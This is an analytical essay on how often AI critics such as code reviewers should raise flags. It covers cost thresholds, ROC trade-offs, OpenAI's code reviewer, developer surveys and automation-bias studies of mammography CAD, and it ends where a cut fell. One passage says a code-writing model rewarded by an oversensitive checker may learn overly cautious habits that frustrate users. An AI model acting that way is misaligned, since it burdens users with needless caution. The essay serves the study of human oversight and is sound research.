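Suppose catching a bug now saves an hour of repairs later, checking a flag takes 10 minutes, and a false flag wastes another 5. The threshold for raising a flag is 15/65, or 23%. A flag with a 50% chance of being right saves 17.5 minutes on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 8.5. If the bug would take ten hours to repair, the threshold falls to 15/605, or 2.5%.

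| Flag | *S* (minutes) | *V* | *F* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 10 | 5 | 23% |
| Serious bug | 600 | 10 | 5 | 2.5% |
| Ordinary bug, with an input that triggers it | 60 | 2 | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug, an hour to check | 60 | 60 | 5 | Never worth raising |
| Serious bug, an hour to check | 600 | 60 | 5 | 11% |
| Typo in a comment | 1 | 2 | 5 | Never worth raising |

Flagging an error gains nothing, even when the critic is certain, if checking the flag is as burdensome as the error. Trębacz and colleagues make this point about typos in a personal research notebook. Checking can also be slow. In a talk about the project, Trębacz recalled several comments that had looked wrong at first and turned out to be right only after an hour of digging.

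*S* is the time a flag saves compared with silence. If the overseer would have caught half of these bugs anyway, an ordinary bug's *S* drops to 30 minutes and the threshold rises to 43%. The formula leaves out any effect of flags on how carefully people read the rest of the work.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

The rule compares *p** with the true chance that a flag is right, but the critic only has its own estimate. Suppose it assigns 30% to flags that are right 10% of the time. They pass the 23% threshold, and every 100 of them waste about 14 hours. If it instead assigns 15% to flags that are right half the time, it withholds them, though each would have saved 17.5 minutes on average. Overseers will notice the first mistake but probably not the second, because they never see the withheld flags.

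Errors in confidence matter only if they move a flag across the threshold. The critic in the earlier 200-flag example stated 90%, 60% and 30% for flags that were right 70%, 50% and 25% of the time. All six numbers are above the 23% threshold for ordinary bugs, so its overconfidence changes no decision about them. If *S* were 50 minutes, the threshold would be 27%, and the critic would wrongly raise the flags it stated at 30%. A developer could fix this by requiring a stated confidence above 30%, without correcting the rest of the scale.

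Low thresholds are much harder to get right. If people check 100 flags that a critic gave a 3% chance of being right, and three are right, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 8.5%. The 2.5% threshold for serious bugs lies inside that interval, so 100 checks can't show whether those flags are worth raising. Earlier tests of stated confidence also showed that many models hardly ever produce numbers this low.

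### Choosing a point on the ROC curve

Some critics offer only a few settings and no usable probability. In that case a developer can choose from the ROC curve. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, write the expected cost per item as

*b*(1 − *s*) × cost of a miss + (1 − *b*)*f* × cost of a false alarm,

where *b* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-alarm rate. Two points on the plot have the same expected cost if the line joining them has the slope

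(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − *b*)/*b*.

In the terms used above, the loss is *V* + *F* for a false flag and *S* − *V* for silence about a real error. For ordinary bugs, when 5% of answers contain errors, the slope is 15/50 × 19 = 5.7, so loosening the critic is worthwhile only while each extra percentage point of false alarms adds at least 5.7 points of sensitivity. For serious bugs, 0.48 points are enough.

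Here are three settings of an imaginary critic that reads 1,000 answers, 50 of them faulty. The last two columns give the net time saved.

| Setting | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Right flags | False flags | Ordinary bugs | Serious bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 2% | 25 | 19 | 16 hours | 241 hours |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 40 | 95 | 10 hours | 370 hours |
| Thorough | 94% | 30% | 47 | 285 | −32 hours | 391 hours |

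Moving from strict to medium raises sensitivity by 30 points and false alarms by 8, a slope of 3.75. That is steep enough to justify the change for serious bugs, but not for ordinary ones. Moving from medium to thorough has a slope of 0.7, which is still steep enough for serious bugs.

The best setting also depends on the base rate. If 200 of the 1,000 answers were faulty, the required slope for ordinary bugs would fall to 1.2, and the medium setting would be the best of the three. The threshold *p** would stay the same because a calibrated probability already includes the base rate, but the critic's confidence would need the base-rate correction described earlier.

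Developers rarely know these costs exactly, and often don't need to. Provost and Fawcett give an example with five sound cases for every bad one, where a false alarm costs $10 to $20 and a miss $200 to $250. The slope then lies between 1/5 and 1/2, and the same classifier is best across the whole range. If the slope could lie anywhere from 1/2 to 3, any of three classifiers could be best, so it would be worth estimating the costs more closely.

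Sometimes the overseer doesn't have time to check every flag. The thorough setting saves the most time on serious bugs, but its 332 flags take 55 hours to check. An overseer with one working day can check about 44, the number the strict setting produces. Provost and Fawcett treat this as finding as many errors as possible with at most *K* flags. If the errors differ in severity, the critic should rank flags by expected time saved instead of by confidence. Flagging a 10% chance of a serious bug saves 45.5 minutes on average, while flagging a 60% chance of an ordinary one saves only 24.

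With a fixed limit, the threshold also has to rise as the amount of work grows. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its weekly number of proposed code changes had more than doubled since the fourth quarter of 2025. If the work doubles and the number of people checking flags stays the same, they can check only half as many flags per change.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI trained its reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for programming, and later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Most earlier automated reviewers were given only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewer can search all the project's files, follow how the change affects other code, and run the code and its tests.

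Even before the special training, this access helped GPT-5 catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. Moving a threshold can't do both, because it only trades missed issues for false alarms, as the length setting in CriticGPT's search did. Extra computing time during review also helped, mostly by improving calibration and reducing false alarms.

For OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced engineers rated the correctness and importance of review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5-Codex made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. GPT-5, given only the changed lines and a default prompt, had found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. The ratings have limits because, as Trębacz said in the talk, even very experienced engineers struggle to judge a comment on code they don't maintain.

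The formula describes what OpenAI wants from the reviewer. In practice, developers adjust the threshold with written instructions, which range from reporting only critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. They can give different instructions for different parts of a project, so a payment system can have a lower threshold than a research notebook.

By October 2025 the reviewer handled more than 100,000 outside code changes a day, as well as OpenAI's own. It commented on 36% of the changes that OpenAI's cloud coding agent wrote entirely. People changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. The reviewer may be a little less accurate on AI-written code, or people may be less willing to revise code they didn't write. More than 80% of reactions to its comments were positive, but people choose whether to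 react, so the reactions may not be representative.

If a code change meant the comment was right, the average comment on AI-written code would save about 15 minutes under the assumptions for ordinary bugs. But the least certain comments could still lose time, and OpenAI would need to know how often those are right to tell whether its threshold is too low.

OpenAI uses a different checker to train its code-writing models. No person reads that checker's objections, so *V* is close to zero and a false alarm does less harm. The checker can therefore object even when its confidence is low. It can also use extra information about what the task required, while the public reviewer often has to infer what a programmer intended.

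Trębacz and colleagues argue that using one checker for both jobs could harm both. A code-writing model rewarded for pleasing an oversensitive checker may learn overly cautious or stylized habits that frustrate users. False alarms in training therefore also do harm, although it appears later and in someone else's work.

### The case for fewer flags

OpenAI put precision first because people bypass slow or noisy safeguards, which then catch nothing. *CR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI code reviewers, likewise uses the ratio of useful comments to noise as a stand-in for developers' trust, and warns that a low ratio can tire developers and lead them to abandon the tool.

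The imaginary critic catches 80% of errors on its medium setting and 50% on its strict one. If overseers read every strict flag, the strict setting helps them find more errors once they ignore more than 37.5% of the medium setting's flags. Testing the critic alone can't establish whether noise would put overseers off that much, because that depends on how they behave.

*OpenCodeReview* (2026) gives an idea of how much precision real tools lose when they catch more issues. Its own reviewer found 12% to 20% of known issues, and 25% to 38% of its comments matched one. Claude Code, run with two of its models, found 23% to 29% of known issues, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched one.

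At roughly the middle of each range, Claude Code would find ten more issues than OpenCodeReview in a test with 100 known issues, and make about 290 more comments. If each comment takes 10 minutes to check and each false flag takes another 5, each additional issue would take about seven hours to find. That is well worth it for a bug that takes ten hours to repair, but not nearly worth it for one that takes an hour. The true figure is probably lower than seven hours, because comments outside the list of known issues can also be right.

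Some tools find more issues than others and are also more precise. Claude Code with a newer model, Claude 4.8 Opus, found 13% of known issues with 16% precision, and OpenCodeReview's better configurations beat it on both measures. OpenCodeReview attributes this to a second pass that discards only comments that the changed code directly contradicts, which removes false flags while keeping correct ones that depend on code elsewhere.

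Flags need to be more precise if a system acts on them automatically than if it shows them to people. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) tested six AI reviewers on short functions. Asking for only a verdict produced fewer false alarms than also asking for an explanation and a fix. If 10% of the code were faulty, 34.7% of the rejections made with the longer prompt would be of correct code under the study's adjudicated error rates, and 59.2% under its audited labels.

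Suppose wrongly blocking a change wastes an hour, so *F* is 60 minutes and the threshold for an ordinary bug rises to 58%. Blocking every rejected change would save time on average under the adjudicated rates, where 65% of rejections are right, but lose time under the audited labels, where 41% are. Whether blocking saves time therefore depends on how the researchers determined which programs were correct.

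### The case for more flags

When a missed error is grave enough, the formula favours sensitivity even if precision is very poor. If an outage loses 100 hours of work, the threshold at the usual checking time is 0.25%, which means one right flag in 400 is enough. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) describes a company in this position. Datadog's customers use its software to diagnose failures in their own systems, so they need it most when something has already failed.

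Datadog ran OpenAI's reviewer on code changes behind its past incidents. Engineers said its comments would have made a difference in more than ten cases, about 22% of those examined, according to *AI Code Review at Scale*. The original reviews had not prevented these incidents, so preventing even a fifth of them could justify many false flags. However, the engineers knew what had gone wrong, which probably made relevant comments easier to recognize. The figure also doesn't show how many false flags Datadog would have to check to prevent those incidents.

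A lower threshold would not necessarily have caught the other 78%, because critics often miss errors for lack of information. *Custom Code Review Rules in AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer missed 42% of project-specific requirements when it had no written rules for the project, and 2% when it had them. Without the rules, telling the reviewer to report every suspicion would mostly have produced guesses.

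### What developers complain about

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company in July and August 2026. Those who answered questions about AI reviewers reported how often they had various problems.

| Problem | Share who met it at least half the time |
|---|---|
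| AI comments missed some important issues | 54% |
| Comments were too wordy or complex | 53% |
| Developers worried that their own review was too thin after relying on AI | 46% |
| Authors did not engage with the comments | 45% |
| Comments were nitpicks | 42% |
| There were too many comments | 39% |
| Comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| Comments were hard or slow to verify | 28% |

Missed issues are the most common complaint, which counts against a strict threshold. But they lead wordiness by only one point, and four other common complaints concern the quality, number or checking of comments. A reviewer that catches most of the important issues still misses some, so many people would report missed issues even with a good tool. The survey also measured how often each problem occurs rather than how serious it is, and one missed security hole can do more harm than a hundred nitpicks.

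Some of the misses again seem to come from a lack of information. About a third of developers said AI feedback was often wrong because the tool lacked unwritten knowledge about the project.

The survey only partly supports the fear that people will abandon noisy tools. One interviewee said that colleagues ignored a review bot because its first versions had been "super noisy", and 11% of respondents had scaled back AI review after complaints or seen others do so. Yet only 4% mostly ignored AI comments on changes they were reviewing, and 89% checked whether the comments were valid. Authors seem less attentive, since respondents often saw them leave AI comments unanswered. The company encouraged its developers to experiment with AI, so people elsewhere may be less patient.

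False flags can also do harm beyond wasting the reader's time. Another interviewee described AI comments that sounded reasonable but made no sense, and said that people had introduced new problems by changing their code to follow them. Such harm makes *F* much larger in the formula.

### What AI and human reviewers raise

Using one threshold for all flags can produce both too many nitpicks and too many missed issues. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) compares what human and AI reviewers comment on at Meta, using a language model to sort 2,000 human comments, 2,000 AI comments and 712 AI comments that engineers had accepted.

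| Subject of the comment | Human | All AI | Accepted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and reliability | 44.4% | 25.5% | 46.1% |
| Code quality and maintainability | 19.2% | 22.9% | 19.0% |
| Security | 19.1% | 2.0% | 20.1% |
| Best practices and standards | 7.2% | 30.8% | 3.5% |
| Performance and efficiency | 6.6% | 2.7% | 8.1% |
| Code design | 3.6% | 16.2% | 3.3% |

Nearly half of the AI comments concerned best practices or design, compared with about a tenth of the human ones. Security's share of the AI comments was a tenth of its share of the human ones. Maddila and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers raise the wrong issues, since engineers accept much the same mix of comments from AI as from people.

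However, the comparison is uneven because the human comments came from reviews that had led to code changes, while the 2,000 AI comments included ones that engineers ignored. People probably also write many style comments that get ignored, so the real gap may be smaller. A low share of security comments also doesn't prove that the AI missed security problems, because a large number of style comments would lower that share too.

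The two AI samples make a fairer comparison. If both represent the same stream of comments, a comment about correctness was about 16 times as likely to be accepted as one about best practices. A comment counted as accepted only if it received a positive reaction, a reply and a fix. That test is strict, but a difference this large is still a strong reason to set a high threshold for comments on best practices and a lower one for comments on correctness.

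Meta's Spotlight reviewer works along these lines. It focuses on correctness, security and performance, checks its findings in a second pass, and shows only the few most severe. Even with that limit, it found 9.7% of the issues that human reviewers had raised on 208 changes with known problems, compared with 3.3% for Meta's existing AI reviewer. Its precision was also higher, at 10.8% compared with 3.6%. But across all 298 changes in the test, including those with no known problem left, the two reviewers had nearly the same precision and sensitivity.

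The threshold can also depend on who receives the flag. Developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues rated a review by the author or an AI tool, before the human review, as the most helpful strategy. An author who knows the code might need 3 minutes to check a flag that takes a colleague 10. For an ordinary bug, this lowers the threshold from 23% to 12%, so the critic could show authors more flags and pass on to reviewers only the ones it is more confident in. The advantage disappears if authors don't understand their own changes. About a quarter of respondents said that, at least half the time, they met authors who could not explain or justify a change.

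## How flags and silence change the errors people make

The threshold formula includes the time each flag adds or saves, but not how a critic changes the way people work. An overseer who has a critic may object more readily, look less closely at work it did not flag, or give up a correct view because a false flag sounds convincing. The critic's own sensitivity and precision don't measure these effects, so measuring them requires people to judge the same work with and without the critic.

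### Testing the same people both ways

Suppose 20 programmers each review 100 programs, half of which contain a bug. Half the programmers use the critic on the first 50 programs and work alone on the rest, and the others do the reverse. Several weeks later, when they have forgotten most of the programs, everyone reviews all 100 again with the conditions swapped. Each programmer has then judged every program with and without the critic, and for each program, half the programmers used the critic first.

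| Program | Number | Judged faulty, working alone | Judged faulty, with the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, and the critic flags the bug | 40 | 60% | 80% |
| Faulty, and the critic is silent | 10 | 50% | 30% |
| Sound, and the critic raises a false flag | 10 | 30% | 50% |
| Sound, and the critic is silent | 40 | 15% | 10% |

The programmers catch 70% of the bugs with the critic and 58% without it, and they overcall 18% of the sound programs either way. These averages don't show that false flags produce more overcalls, or that silence about a faulty program makes people miss bugs they would have caught alone. A developer needs all four rows to predict the effect of raising the critic's threshold, which moves programs from the flagged rows to the silent ones.

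*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes a quicker design that many CAD trials used. A radiologist records a judgement, looks at the software's marks and immediately records a second judgement. This design measures what the marks add, but it is a poor measure of the effect of silence, because the radiologist searches the whole image before learning which parts the software left unmarked.

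The analysis has to allow for variation among both readers and cases. If 19 people each judge 31 faulty items, they produce 589 verdicts, but these aren't 589 independent pieces of evidence. One unusually hard item affects all 19 people, and one careless person affects all 31 items. For *R* readers and *C* cases, the variance of the average change in sensitivity is roughly

(variance between readers)/*R* + (variance between cases)/*C* + (remaining variance)/(*R* × *C*).

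Suppose the critic's effect has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between readers and 30 between cases, and the remaining variation in individual verdicts has a standard deviation of 50. The standard error is then 6 points. Treating the verdicts as independent would give 2.4 points and make many chance results look significant. Recruiting 100 readers instead of 19 would lower the standard error only to 5.5 points, while using 100 faulty cases with the same 19 readers would lower it to 3.7.

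Reader tests also differ from everyday work in how often there is something to find. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of women with and without cancer, whereas standard screening in a large Swedish trial found about five cancers per 1,000 women. Readers may become more suspicious when cancers are common, or more alert because they know it is a test. But a well-powered study of CAD's effect on sensitivity in ordinary practice needs about 750,000 mammograms. So the evidence consists of small, controlled tests and large, uncontrolled comparisons, and it helps to have both.

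### Telling better judgement from a lower threshold

An overseer can catch more errors by getting better at telling faulty work from sound work, or just by objecting more often. Signal detection theory separates the two. In its model, every item arouses some suspicion, and the overseer objects when that suspicion exceeds a threshold. Suspicion about sound items follows a bell curve, and suspicion about faulty items follows another of the same width, centered at a higher level. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is called d′ and measures discrimination.

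If *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *p* of the area to its left, then

d′ = *z*(sensitivity) − *z*(overcall rate).

The threshold, measured from the peak for sound items, is −*z*(overcall rate).

In the example, d′ is 0.20 + 0.92 = 1.12 for the programmers alone and 0.52 + 0.92 = 1.44 with the critic, while the threshold stays at 0.92. The critic has therefore improved their ability to tell buggy programs from sound ones. If they had only lowered their threshold until they caught 70% of the bugs, they would have wrongly judged 28% of the sound programs buggy instead of 18%.

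A lower threshold for objecting can still be worthwhile if missed errors do serious harm. But an organisation can lower the threshold without a critic, by asking its reviewers to object more often.

### What CAD did to radiologists' judgements

Between 1998 and 2002, seven of 43 mammography facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado began using computer-aided detection (CAD) software. Researchers linked 429,345 mammograms from all 43 to cancer registries. After the seven facilities installed the software, their radiologists called back 13.2% of women, up from 10.1%, and biopsies rose by 19.7%. The rate at which they found cancer barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms.

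By one estimate, radiologists using computer-aided detection (CAD) software saw nearly 2,000 false marks for each mark on a cancer. For each additional cancer CAD helped detect, radiologists would call back about 157 women and 15 would have biopsies.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* tested 19 Italian radiologists on harder cases. The 120 cases were mammograms from 89 healthy women and from 31 women who had received a clear result but developed cancer within two years. The radiologists first read all the cases alone, then read them again one or two weeks later with printouts of the software's marks.

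Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 American radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. Of these radiologists, 107 read some mammograms with CAD and others without it, so each one's performance with and without CAD can be compared, though on different images.

The table gives d′ and the threshold for each comparison, calculated from the published rates. In each cell, the figure without CAD comes first.

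| Comparison | Sensitivity | False call-backs | d′ | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities, before and after CAD | 80.4% → 84.0% | 9.8% → 12.8% | 2.15 → 2.13 | 1.29 → 1.14 |
| 19 Italian radiologists | 32.2% → 42.1% | 16.9% → 23.9% | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.96 → 0.71 |
| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists | 87.3% → 85.3% | 8.6% → 8.4% | 2.51 → 2.43 | 1.37 → 1.38 |
| Lehman and colleagues, 107 who read both ways | 89.6% → 83.3% | 10.4% → 9.3% | 2.52 → 2.29 | 1.26 → 1.32 |

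In the first two comparisons, the threshold fell and d′ hardly changed. On these figures, the marks mainly made radiologists more willing to call women back, without helping them tell cancers from healthy tissue.

The calculation for the seven facilities is rough, though. Only 156 women there had cancers after CAD arrived, so the rise in sensitivity was not statistically significant, and the true change in d′ could plausibly be anywhere from −0.29 to +0.25. The calculation also assumes that both bell curves have the same width, which may be wrong.

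A fuller analysis of the same records points to a real loss of discrimination with CAD. It included facilities that never used CAD, adjusted for the women's age and breast density and the radiologists' experience, and used radiologists' full scale of assessments instead of only whether they called a woman back. The area under the ROC curve was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it, which corresponds to a fall in d′ from 1.98 to 1.60 under the equal-width assumption. However, the adjusted comparison is partly between different facilities, which may have differed in unrecorded ways. Neither calculation suggests that CAD improved discrimination.

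The scoring causes a different problem in the results for the Italian radiologists. If a radiologist had called a woman back when reading alone, that counted as a call-back with CAD too, whatever the radiologist decided the second time. Only a new call-back on a case with a marked lesion could change the result. The researchers chose this rule because the software is meant to add suspicions, not remove them. But the rule means that neither sensitivity nor false call-backs can fall. Even radiologists who ignored the marks and were just inconsistent from one week to the next would have appeared to become more sensitive and less specific.

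In Lehman and colleagues' data, CAD did not lower the threshold. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without it, and the ROC area over the range of false-alarm rates seen in practice was 0.84 with CAD and 0.88 without. Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without CAD, the odds of catching a cancer instead of missing it were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% interval 0.29 to 0.97).

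Lehman and colleagues advise caution about that last result because it comes from a subgroup. These radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's overall cancer rate. The researchers adjusted for factors such as the women's age and the time since their last mammogram, but they did not assign CAD at random, so clinics may have used it more for difficult cases.

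CAD's defenders have argued that radiologists in the early studies were still learning to use the software, and that those studies used film instead of digital images. Lehman and colleagues answered both objections by using only digital mammograms and by showing that their results did not change when they left out each radiologist's first year with CAD.

The studies of older computer-aided detection (CAD) are open to the objection that the software was old. Modern systems find cancers much more reliably, and they can improve discrimination in reader tests. Hall (2025) describes a test with 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms in which the area under the ROC curve was 4% higher with AI, but sensitivity and specificity at the radiologists' usual threshold did not differ. In the Swedish MASAI trial, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading,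 although AI also changed how many people read each mammogram. The record of older CAD is therefore poor evidence that good flags can't help, but better evidence that a tool can catch many errors in laboratory tests without making its users more accurate.

The marks also influenced which cancers radiologists found. CAD is best at marking calcifications, specks of calcium that are often the visible sign of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. At the seven facilities, ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 28% to 37% of the cancers radiologists detected. Lehman and colleagues also found more of it with CAD (1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 0.9 without), but no increase in invasive cancers. A critic that is best at finding one type of bug could similarly change which bugs its overseers find without increasing the number of serious bugs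 they catch.

### Silence and missed errors

Radiologists are not supposed to drop a suspicion because the software left that spot unmarked, but the test with 19 radiologists suggests that this rule is hard to follow. The software failed to mark 16 of the 31 cancers. Across 304 readings of those 16 cancers, radiologists reported a suspicion 77 times when reading alone and 31 times when they had the software's printouts.

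The published figures don't show that drop because of the scoring rule. If the radiologists' actual second readings of unmarked cancers had counted, total detections with CAD would have been at most 202 out of 589, or 34%, instead of the published 42%. The figure without CAD was 32%, so almost all of the apparent gain depends on assuming that radiologists don't change their readings when CAD leaves a cancer unmarked.

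Other researchers have found a similar pattern. Patient Care reports a study in which radiologists looked for cancers that appeared as visible masses.

| Cancers | Found without CAD | Found with CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by the software | 82.7% | 83.1% |
| Not marked | 37.4% | 30.1% |

CAD's silence changed detection by about 7 points. Comparing only the figures with CAD would suggest a drop of 53 points, because unmarked cancers are harder to see in any case. The first column makes it possible to account for that difference.

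Whether a critic raises or lowers an overseer's sensitivity depends on how often it is silent about real errors. If *s* is the critic's sensitivity, the overall change is

*s* × (gain when it flags the error) − (1 − *s*) × (loss when it is silent).

With a gain of 0.4 points and a loss of 7.3, the software would have to mark about 95% of these cancers to break even. The small gain suggests that radiologists were already finding most of the cancers the software could mark. Flags would help much more if the critic caught errors that its overseers usually miss.

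Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with modern AI. Ten experienced British readers judged 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial system that marked suspicious regions and scored them from 0 to 100. Readers' median sensitivity to the 14 cancers that the AI missed fell from 71% without it to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also searched these cases slightly less actively with the AI, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

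A loss of 32 points is very large. If a critic catches 80% of errors, its silence on the other 20% would lower the overseer's overall sensitivity by 6.4 points. To make up for that, correct flags would have to raise detection of the errors the critic catches by 8 points.

The effect of silence may be smaller than this, because the readers always worked alone first and may have been more cautious about calling patients back in the second round. Their false call-backs also fell, from 79% to 61%, on 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged. Under the equal-width assumption, the same shift in threshold would lower sensitivity from 71% to about 51%. On this rough estimate, general caution could explain up to 20 of the 32 points, which would still leave a substantial effect of at least 12 points from silence.

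*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the study's other limits include the small number of healthy cases on which the AI was silent and the readers' lack of experience with AI. More experience could make readers better at noticing when the system fails, but it could also make them trust it more, since a good system in ordinary use misses far fewer cancers than the 14 out of 60 cases here.

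An overall average can hide such effects completely. In *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed a British trial of CAD in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms both with and without the software. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the standard analysis had found no net effect on detection. When the group took account of each reader's skill and each case's difficulty, they found that CAD helped some decisions and harmed others.

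Several years earlier, the group had studied cancers that the software failed to mark, including cases in which it marked another part of the mammogram (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2005, *AUTOMATION BIAS IN MEDICAL DECISION MAKING*). Those cases matter for AI critics because a false flag can keep an overseer busy while the real error is elsewhere. Alberdi concluded that the computer was "biasing people's decisions".

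Silence does not always mislead people. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers called back 29 of the 193 women whose cancers had no correctly placed mark. These readers had two months of training, during which the share of cancers gradually fell from 25% to 5%, and they examined each mammogram before seeing the marks. The study did not test the same readers without computer-aided detection, so it can't show how many more of those cancers they would have found alone.

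Warnings may also help if they are strong enough. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling people about CAD's drawbacks beforehand had no effect on over-reliance at first. A stronger warning with fuller instructions reduced it, and did so again when cancers were rarer.

Misses that follow silence are also easy to misinterpret. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI system read mammograms before a second reader did. The second reader missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. In 32 of those, the AI had also found nothing, and in the other 13, the second reader dismissed a correct AI flag. Many of the cancers that both missed were probably just hard to see. Only a comparison with unaided readings of the same images could show how many of these misses were due to the AI.

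### False flags and overcalls

People are more likely to act on items that a machine has flagged, especially when the flag looks confident. In the study of mark sizes, the software drew larger marks where its score was higher.

| Case | Called back with a small mark | Called back with a large mark |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, possible mass | 5% | 10% |
| Healthy, calcifications only | 3% | 45% |
| Cancer, mass correctly marked | 71% | 94% |
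| Cancer, calcifications correctly marked | 79% | 68% |

The 45% is 5 out of 11 cases, and the fall in the last row could easily be chance. The larger problem is that the software gives big marks to spots that look like cancer, and radiologists would call back many of the same women without seeing any marks. To isolate the effect of stated confidence, an experimenter would have to show the same spot with a large mark to some radiologists and with a small mark to others.

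Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on BI-RADS, the standard American scale. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

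| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggested category was too high, inexperienced radiologists also followed it significantly more often than either of the other groups.

These figures compare accuracy with right advice (about 80%) to accuracy with wrong advice (about 20%), though they are sometimes misread as showing how far wrong advice lowered accuracy from its unaided level. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 50% of these mammograms correctly alone, right advice raised their accuracy by 30 points and wrong advice lowered it by 30. If they would have rated only 30% correctly alone, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by just 10 points. Measuring over-reliance therefore requires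 unaided judgements.

A control group would give researchers a baseline for measuring how flags and silence change people's errors. The Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions* describes an experiment in which different groups worked with CAD that was right in 33%, 66% or 83% of trials, and another group worked without CAD. At each accuracy level, some participants knew the figure and others did not. This kind of design also lets researchers see whether people adjust their trust to the system's accuracy.

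Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, raises two further objections to Dratsch and colleagues' experiment: the system was simulated, and its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The results therefore show that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this happens in practice. But the high error rate doesn't necessarily exaggerate the harm from each wrong suggestion, because people who often encounter mistakes have more reason to become suspicious than people who rarely see one.

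Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists check 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels that can burst. The study used real AI software, and half the scans contained at least one false flag from it. Each radiologist judged every scan both with and without the AI, over two sessions at least four weeks apart. In each session, they had the AI for one set of scans and not for the other.

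False flags strongly affected the three inexperienced radiologists. They rated 19 of 30 falsely flagged spots as certainly not an aneurysm without AI, but only 7 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the spots with AI, compared with 9 without it. The three most experienced radiologists gave that rating to 19 of the 30 spots both with and without AI. The change among radiologists with intermediate experience was not statistically significant.

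The AI nevertheless helped the inexperienced readers overall. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, though that drop could be due to chance. Lowering their threshold alone would have raised their sensitivity to only about 83% for the same loss of specificity, so the flags seem to have also improved their discrimination. However, the AI made no mistakes in the ten scans without false flags, so the study was well suited to showing the benefits of correct flags but provided little evidence about the effects of silence.

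Readers at every level of experience were faster with AI, and the average reading time fell from 179 seconds to 136. This is a benefit, but readers may have saved some of that time by searching unflagged areas less. Many readers assumed that the software was tuned to catch nearly everything and worried little about what it might miss. Readers also said that having AI results encourages complacency.

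Two of the nine said they would feel compelled to follow up a flag for legal reasons even if they doubted it. This would raise overcalls without changing what the radiologist believes, so measuring only people's stated suspicion would miss part of the effect. An overseer of an AI critic could face similar pressure if the organisation records every flag that people dismiss.

Experience helps explain why false flags can have opposite effects. The readers in Taib and colleagues' test had a median of 14 years' experience, and they made fewer overcalls when the AI raised false flags. For example, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious spot on one healthy mammogram when reading alone, but two did when the AI put three marks on it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that these marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Readers may have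 found the low scores reassuring, or they may have been more cautious in the second round.

But experience protected radiologists much less in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, where even very experienced ones followed many wrong suggestions. One likely reason is that the form of the advice made it harder to check. A mark shows a radiologist where to look, and an expert can quickly see whether anything is there. A suggested category is a conclusion about the whole mammogram, so checking it means redoing most of the reading.

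Taib and colleagues conclude that developers should set thresholds to reduce missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks. But they also advise against adding marks, because their readers needed 34 seconds for cases with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds for cases with none. The inexperienced radiologists in the aneurysm study did not reliably dismiss false flags. A low threshold is safer if the overseers are experts who can check a flag quickly.

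### Critics that argue in words

Unlike a mark, a written critique gives reasons, and how much they help depends on how easily the overseer can check them.

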